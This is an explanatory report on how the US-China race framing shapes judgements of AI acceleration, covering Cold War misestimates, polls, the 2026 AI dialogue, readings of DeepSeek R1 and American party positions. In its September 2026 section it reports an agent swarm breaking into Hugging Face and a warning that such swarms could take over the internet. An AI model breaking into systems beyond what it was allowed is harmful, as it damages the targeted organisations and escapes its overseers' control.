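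Rendall and colleagues accept that AI is speeding up, and think its large part in AI engineering may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. But they dispute that China is in a race to reach superintelligence first. They write that some Americans who promote the race may believe in it, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

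The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, accepts the hawk's worry about slowing alone. The group's July 2026 plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by America and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it, chip makers would sell only to licensed customers and both countries would send inspectors. The planners estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the plan worked, America could slow down without raising China's chance of winning, which would change the hawk's calculation.

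Verification is therefore the main point of dispute between hawks and advocates of a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would make it less useful to track chips. But the plan would also require AI companies to disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Outsiders could then check evidence of acceleration much more thoroughly than they can now.

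### The missile gap and Team B

The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would soon have that could reach the United States. They could see little of Soviet territory, so they based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting about his missiles.

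| American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in about mid-1961 |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force view, August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA view, August 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy view, August 1960 | 50 |
| Intelligence estimate after satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | About 4 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap", but the gap actually favoured the United States. The armed services' estimates of Soviet missile numbers also matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new weapons built in response, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Even the lowest estimate was more than ten times too high.

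In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, allowed a panel of outside experts known as Team B to reinterpret the agency's secret evidence. Most of the panel already thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they actually had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

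Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting American submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Analysts who treat missing evidence as a sign of secrecy will see a rival as a threat even when they find nothing.

Team B's members did have grounds for suspicion. After wrongly warning of a missile gap in the Soviets' favor, American analysts had spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many missiles the Soviets would build. Overestimating and underestimating a rival are both dangerous, and analysts who have just made one error may overcorrect. Similarly, Americans who had underrated Chinese AI had reason to reconsider after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

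Satellites settled the missile question because missiles need large, visible launch sites. Analysts can count data centres from space too, but a building's size does not show how capable its models are or how much of the research AI is doing. A claim that China has secretly automated its AI research would therefore be hard to disprove. Treating AI as a race with China can also make evidence from American companies harder to check, since a company can say that publishing details would help China.

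### Polls on speed and China

The public has been much less receptive than officials to the framing of AI as a race with China. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans. The survey presented the "better us than China" argument for AI in five different questions, and a majority rejected it each time, Vox reported. For example, 67% wanted to limit how powerful AI models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, while 14% disagreed.

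Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters a similar question in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages the risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A majority of every group favoured the careful approach, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development.

Both polls show that mentioning China does not automatically win people over. But "careful" is an appealing word, and neither question described what losing to China would involve. The polls also cannot show how much mentioning China affected the answers, because everyone asked about the race heard it. To measure that, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for a random half of the sample. Both polls asked about policy, not about whether AI is accelerating.

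In a 2018 experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read a nationalist case for staying ahead of China, a warning about arms races, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. The messages did little to change people's preferences between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. But the experiment is old, and participants read only a short message, whereas voters hear about the race repeatedly from leaders they trust.

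Two surveys from 2026 provide indirect evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI. Some may reason, as a hawk would, that their own country needs a dangerous technology, but the survey cannot show why they answered as they did. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries including China, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. Seeing AI as dangerous can therefore go with support for both military AI and regulation.

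Neither survey varied the wording about a race. Researchers could show Americans the same evidence that a laboratory had doubled its pace of research, tell some that the laboratory was American and others that it was Chinese, and then ask about each of the three claims separately. If race framing works in two directions, people told about the Chinese laboratory should be more willing to believe in the acceleration and less willing to slow American companies.

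Unfavourable polls do not prevent securitization, because the audience that must be persuaded may be small. A president can loosen rules or restrict exports without persuading most people, and Congress can fund a programme that few voters have heard of.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese officials have talked publicly about controlling AI much more than about how fast it is improving. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said the two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so its report shows how China wants its position to look.

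Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he said Xi seemed to like it too. China's foreign ministry was more guarded. It said in a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* that it respected America's wording, that AI technologies were "continuously developing" and that all parties could discuss the matter further. The ministry did not adopt the term or comment on whether AI was speeding up its own development. Its caution could reflect doubt, politeness, or a wish not to reveal what China knows.

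Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, has since concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree, though they judge only China's public statements and behaviour. A China hawk would answer that a country racing in secret would behave the same way in public.

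Some Chinese commentators and Trump have each taken ambiguous events as proof of their own country's success in the AI race. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and they expected American restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Trump, by contrast, said that people were attacking AI and data centres only because America was so far ahead.

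Chinese academics have sounded more hopeful about cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) called its long-term prospects "promising". After the Shenzhen meeting, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that both countries had to manage their differences over new American limits on remote access to advanced chips.

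Chinese people are also much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In Stanford University research that Sacks cited at Davos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% of Americans. Sacks saw this as a warning about American pessimism, but people can be optimistic about AI without wanting to race.

### The September 2026 dialogue

Until recently, the US and Chinese governments seemed to be refusing to discuss the dangers of AI, a technology each hopes to lead, as they would if rivalry always determined policy. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes how the trade talks set up in May left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

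In September, however, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. Two weeks before the agreement, Trump had insisted that winning was what mattered. This is good evidence that a leader can frame AI as a race and still cooperate with the rival.

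On November 10, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own.

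None of this commits either country to slowing AI development. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He accepts that AI can cause incidents serious enough to warn a rival about, but refuses to slow development.

The incident channel was also vague when the leaders announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and had not specified which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. An AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would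 be one likely reason for an alert.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most America and China can agree on. He argues that cooperation is harder because China, though behind, is near enough to believe it can catch up. The Cold War supports some of his caution. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

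The dialogue could still affect how each government judges evidence of acceleration. If the two countries shared methods for testing models, officials in each might trust the other country's results more than a company's announcement. But a test of whether a model is safe to release does not measure how soon its successor will arrive. Measuring that would require the governments to share the kind of internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

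## How factions read the release of DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Outsiders could download and test R1, unlike most evidence of AI acceleration, but people still drew opposite conclusions from it. Within about ten days, prominent people had cited it as proof both that American export controls had failed and that they were working. They also cited it as proof that Donald Trump was right to scrap Joe Biden's AI rules and that open models were winning. Many investors concluded that American companies were overspending on chips.

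### What R1 could do and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. It first trained a general model, V3, on a huge collection of text, and released it in December 2024. It then gave the model difficult problems and rewarded correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, the second stage raised the score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%.

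*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, compares the finished version with o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on general release at the time:

| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

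DeepSeek ran the R1 tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Some outside evidence came on January 24, when R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in a public ranking based on blind votes and adjusted for writing style. R1 had roughly caught up with o1 in mathematics and coding, though not in factual knowledge. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December.

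The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3, not R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases it on 2.788 million GPU hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of buying the chips.

Many people lost track of these limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it excluded research costs, though DeepSeek had said so itself. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) mentions the missing research costs but mistakenly gives the figure as the cost of R1 and dates R1 to December. In public debate, people could just as easily lose track of the wide margin around METR's estimate that Anthropic has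 doubled its pace.

Nvidia made the H800 by weakening its H100 to comply with American export rules of 2022. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s but probably owned many more chips. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion, though he could not confirm the reports.

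On January 27, Nvidia's share price fell by 17%, which cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion. V3 and its cost had been public for a month, but R1 and its popular free app had since drawn attention to them.

### Seven readings of one release

On January 29, Dario Amodei published his essay supporting tighter export controls. The same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. The table lists these two readings with five others.

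| Reading | Who offered it | Date in 2025 | Stake or earlier position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls had failed | Brookings and other critics | January 29 | Critics already thought controls would push China to innovate |
| Controls were working and should be tighter | Dario Amodei | January 29 | He ran a competitor and had called for tighter controls weeks earlier |
| Lighter regulation was right | David Sacks | January 27 | He was defending a week-old decision by Trump |
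| Open models were winning | Yann LeCun | Late January | His employer, Meta, released open models |
| Spending on chips was excessive | Investors who sold shares | January 27 | They could lose money if AI companies bought fewer chips |
| This was a "Sputnik moment" | Marc Andreessen | January 26 | He invested in AI start-ups and opposed strict regulation |
| This was a "wake-up call" | Donald Trump | January 27 | He had just promoted a $500 billion plan for data centres |

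Every group except the investors drew a conclusion that suited what it already thought or was already doing. This does not show that the groups were wrong, or even biased, because a person with a well-founded view should expect new evidence to fit it.

### Export controls

The critics of export controls were right that DeepSeek had done a lot with limited hardware. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 11 times as many GPU hours (30.84 million), on the better H100 chips, to train a Llama model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. But this doesn't show that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency, because every AI company wants to get more from its chips.

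V3 was also a poor test of the controls in force by January 2025, because it ran on chips that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have much effect. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary republished by the think tank RAND, called for making the controls "smarter" rather than abandoning them.

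Amodei's case rested on the normal fall in costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality drops about fourfold each year, so a model matching year-old American ones should cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two in effective training cost. A model that was both a year later and somewhat worse could therefore cost an eighth as much without breaking the trend:

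4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

Amodei said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that meant $30 million, V3 cost a little less than a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend would predict. His numbers are rough and partly private, but the argument is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He accepted that DeepSeek had made real engineering advances, and thought V3 was more innovative than R1.

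Amodei's argument that the controls were working is weaker. He pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly had some chips that Nvidia sold before a ban, some that were still legal and some that were probably smuggled. He took this as a sign that the government was closing loopholes, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only the best chips. But he could also have cited a bad model from DeepSeek as a success for the controls.

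He also argued that future models would need millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle than tens of thousands. If America and its allies alone had those chips, they might gain a lasting lead. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that China could steal the finished models almost immediately, but conceded that it might still not have enough chips to run them widely.

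Amodei updated his view of the competition but not his view of export controls. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek might now be among the few companies able to train leading models, which he called a milestone and a concern.

### Regulation, openness and spending

In a post on X quoted by NBC DFW, Sacks wrote that R1 showed "that President Trump was right to rescind" Biden's executive order on AI. He thought the order had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. The Daily Wire's *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'* quotes Trump making the same complaint about Biden's "destructive" rules.

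R1 provided very little support for this. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1. By then American companies had worked under it for more than a year and were still ahead. The order mainly required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴, about one thirty-fourth of that, so an American company could have trained the same model without reaching the threshold. China also had extensive AI regulations, as Meyer pointed out.

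LeCun wrote that the news showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who saw China overtaking America were misreading it. He had good grounds to say that open models had become competitive, since R1 came close to o1 and anyone could use it freely. But coming close to o1 did not put open models ahead of proprietary ones, and o3 was on its way. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that R1 was not fully open source, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data.

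Investors who sold Nvidia seem to have assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling" and argued that cheaper training could raise demand if companies used the savings to train better models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that it could raise demand if lower prices attracted more customers. Both men ran companies that were spending heavily on computing. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher with less at stake, told Meyer that investors seemed to think a company could copy the leaders cheaply and capture much of the gain. He said nobody yet knew whether that was true.

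Some people rejected the cost figure. The technology executive Neal Khosla, whose father was an early investor in OpenAI, called DeepSeek a Chinese "state psyop" and accused it of faking its low costs in a post reproduced in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025). Khosla offered no evidence in the post, and V3's published size and design made the reported cost believable.

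### Sputnik and the wake-up call

People could use Andreessen's one-sentence comparison with Sputnik to support almost any policy. Sputnik led to both heavy American spending on science and the missile-gap scare. Andreessen's own firm drew an optimistic lesson. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) recalled how the shock of 1957 led to decades of American dominance. Cheap open models also benefited many of the start-ups the firm had invested in.

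Trump treated R1 as both a warning and potentially good news. The Hill's *Trump* reports that he called it a wake-up call and told American companies to be "laser-focused on competing to win". In the same speech, he said it could be "very much a positive development" because companies might not have to spend so much. He had promoted Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan, less than a week earlier, and did not withdraw his support.

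Neither statement contained a prediction that later events could clearly contradict. Both were reasonable if they meant only that a Chinese company had become a serious competitor.

### Where opponents agreed

If party loyalty had determined how people read R1, Republicans and Democrats should have disagreed about it. In Congress, the most visible responses were bipartisan:

- John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, led the House committee on competition with China. They asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell there.
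- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged the incoming commerce secretary to tighten controls on chips.
- Representatives Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed banning the DeepSeek app from government devices.

Republicans disagreed about the release. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasts the same-day reactions of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and the president. Hawley proposed a bill to cut off much of the exchange of AI technology with China, while Andreessen's firm was calling DeepSeek a gift. People's views on China, open models and regulation predicted how they read the release much better than party did.

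Commercial rivals agreed on some points too. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive for its price, and Nvidia praised it as an advance. Nvidia and Amodei disagreed about selling chips to China, but both expected demand for chips to stay strong.

Altman also came closest to changing his mind in public. At the end of January, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models and needed a different strategy. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. OpenAI made most of its money from closed models, so his remark went against his company's interests, unlike LeCun's praise of openness. It may also have pleased the developers he was addressing, however.

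These people were prominent and spoke for themselves, so we can't infer from their statements how common each reading was. A systematic count of news reports and social-media posts would measure that better. But the bipartisan letters are good evidence that a technical event can divide people by policy and interest rather than by party. Members of Congress from both parties already saw China as a rival, and R1 gave them a shared reason to act.

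### How the readings have held up

The claim that companies were wasting money on chips did worst, at least as a prediction of their spending. Meta had planned to spend up to $65 billion on infrastructure in 2025 but spent about $72 billion. Nvidia regained its lost value within months and passed $4 trillion in July. A year later, Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*, though also something of a lesson. The expected collapse in demand did not happen, though rising investment does not prove that the money was well spent.

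Later evidence supports the published cost within its stated limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used general formulas to predict that V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The check is only partly independent, because outsiders can verify the model's size but have to trust DeepSeek on how much text it was trained on.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek now put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which brings the total for the two official training stages to about $5.9 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.9 million and $1.6 billion figures are compatible because the first covers the final training and the second covers equipment that the company could use for many projects.

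In the revised paper, DeepSeek also responds to the suspicion that it had copied OpenAI. It acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it collected the pages in the ordinary way and did not add such answers on purpose. OpenAI had claimed in January 2025 to have evidence of deliberate copying, and the paper cannot settle that dispute.

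LeCun was half right. By late 2025, open models were strong competitors to closed ones but had not overtaken them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 study. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months. Many of the best open models were Chinese, so it was a mistake to treat their success as an alternative to China's.

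These figures count against Amodei's prediction that the period when several companies could produce good reasoning models would end quickly as training became more expensive. Chinese companies kept releasing such models. His account of falling costs has held up much better, as has his view that R1 was no reason to sell Nvidia shares.

The dispute over export controls remains open. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its latest model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, which fits the view that a chip shortage was holding the company back. But nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. Washington also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed its sale again that summer, so the controls never stayed fixed long enough to give a clean test.

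## Where American party leaders have stood on AI, 2023 to 2026

In early 2025, Republicans and Democrats in Congress responded to DeepSeek's R1 with joint letters and bills. By September 2026, the Republican president was calling fears about AI a hoax, and the leader of the House Democrats was demanding immediate action from Congress. Each party has prominent members who disagree with its leaders, so voters have heard differing views from their own side.

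### From Biden's order to a 99–1 vote

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

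The next month, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill a new industry. He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Republicans in Congress disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium. Many Republicans wanted states to remain free to protect children and artists. But senators were less united than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going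 to fail.

### State laws, Anthropic and a cancelled ceremony

Trump then tried to do by executive order some of what the Senate had rejected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that kept them. He argued that America needed a single national framework to keep pace with China. David Sacks, then his main adviser on AI, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that an executive order "can't block states". Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

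Voters could learn whom to distrust from the administration's dispute with Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. The government also temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Much of the evidence of AI acceleration comes from Anthropic, so a Republican who has heard officials call the company dangerous or dishonest has a reason to discount that evidence, even if the officials never mentioned it.

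Other officials took Anthropic's models seriously. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Some of Trump's allies wanted the government to help vet the most capable systems.

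Trump was due to sign an AI order on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said he did not like parts of the text or want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Two days earlier, Vance had said that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation. On June 2, Trump signed an order listed as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" in the government's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

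### The exchange of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for slowing down because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He wrote that AI was improving at an accelerating rate, so a similar swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with a slowdown. Altman added that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

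Sacks answered the same day, writing that companies should "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and questioning whether their motives were "purely altruistic", according to theindependent.co's *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*, which relays CNBC's reporting. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. On Sunday, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session.

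Trump posted about AI repeatedly on Monday, September 14. He wrote that predictions such as "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" were a hoax. He said the people making them, and those who said data centres were bad for their neighbourhoods, were "the same people" who had predicted that climate change would end the world. Stan (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also likened the fears to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

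Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, in a post quoted in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026). The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a strong and smart president. He credited his administration with stopping Amodei from doing bad things, and said Amodei was now posing as a "perfect little angel". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

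Vance found this odd too. "It feels a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse," he told reporters, as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. He seemed to mean that large companies wanted rules that would hurt their competitors, the concern he had raised in Paris.

Johnson's fuller statement on Tuesday was milder than the president's. He said that "AI is serious" and that companies had to develop it safely, but that they "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". He opposed a moratorium because he thought America would lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. The day before, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had called for "decisive congressional action immediately", as some AI leaders were recommending. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes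 both statements. Most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the election, and Democrats seemed ready to wait until they controlled at least one chamber.

A company can slow down on its own, as Sacks suggested, but it may lose customers to rivals that don't. An agreement between countries would reduce that problem, though Sacks had some reason to doubt that China would join one. Vance was right that large companies can benefit from regulation, but that doesn't show their warnings are false. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, also suspected the companies' motives. Their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were rapidly spending investors' money.

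Trump's comparison with climate change could be much more effective as a cue to Republicans than as an argument. The argument is weak because some of AI's critics, such as his former adviser Steve Bannon, are not climate campaigners. But Republicans have spent decades hearing their leaders dispute climate warnings, and Trump was telling them to put warnings about AI in the same category. The Zika experiment suggests that linking a new risk to an old dispute can change who worries about it.

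### The accord and a new name for AI

Trump soon complicated his message. On September 19, he announced plans for a federal "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" to oversee the industry, according to Thrasher (2026), *President Trump announces plans to create an 'AI Force'*. Ten days later, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories included Amodei, whom he had mocked two weeks earlier.

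The accord provides for internal and external reviews of AI, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation. Trump could reasonably present it as proof that companies can police themselves. But safety reviews would have little purpose if every danger were imaginary, so his "hoax" posts are an incomplete guide to what his administration believes.

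On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal agencies' official communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as the start of a new era. Some Democrats want to ban superintelligence in the narrower sense researchers use, and a voter who has picked up Trump's usage could mistake their proposal for a ban on all AI.

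### Divisions within each party

On September 15, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, both spoke in favour of restricting AI at an event in Washington. Bannon had also criticised Trump's order against state laws. Bannon's main opponents on the right are people with ties to the technology industry, such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, who see regulation as a threat to American start-ups and to the country's lead over China.

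Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone further than many Democrats in seeking to regulate AI. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Another of his bills would ban AI companions for children. It has a dozen co-sponsors from both parties, including the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee.

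Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes these proposals, argued in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (April 2026) that Republican bills tended to regulate the technology itself, while Democratic bills tended to regulate its misuse, such as deepfakes. The article generalises from a few examples, several of them Hawley's, but its claim does not fit a simple picture of cautious Democrats and permissive Republicans.

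Republicans also disagree about whether the federal government should limit state AI laws. House leaders such as Steve Scalise of Louisiana support broad limits, and Kat Cammack of Florida says companies can't survive under 50 different sets of rules. Republicans who favour states' rights object, as do some family groups. In an NPR interview quoted by NEPM, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said that Texas, Florida and Utah had been holding technology companies to account while Congress did little.

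Democrats who favour the strictest limits want to halt advanced AI development, while others mainly want rules on privacy, jobs or electricity bills. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a moderate Democrat, dismissed a proposed moratorium on building data centres as absurd at an Axios event, according to Reporter.gr. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one the following year. The pro-industry network Leading the Future has supported Democrats too, including Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida.

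Newsweek tried to measure these differences by rating every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects, based on votes, sponsored bills and public statements. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the averages for national security as 4.4 and 3.9, a gap less than a third the size of the one on data centres.

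The scorecard is better evidence than a few quotations because it covers everyone. But it depends on journalists' judgement, and two parties can have similar averages even if members within each party disagree widely. The scorecard also has no category for whether AI is speeding up its own development. Roll-call votes don't fill that gap, because members of Congress vote on laws rather than on factual questions like this one.

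### AI in the midterm campaign

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans.

Democratic candidates used data centres to talk about AI as a local issue. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused the Republican senator Jon Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and defeated him. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising a moratorium on new data centres. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, ran advertisements about his opponent's remark that Texas had plenty of room for data centres.

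Trump had made data centres a harder subject for Republican candidates. In August, he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". About 75% of the data centres under construction were in mostly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026), so his remark insulted many Republican voters.

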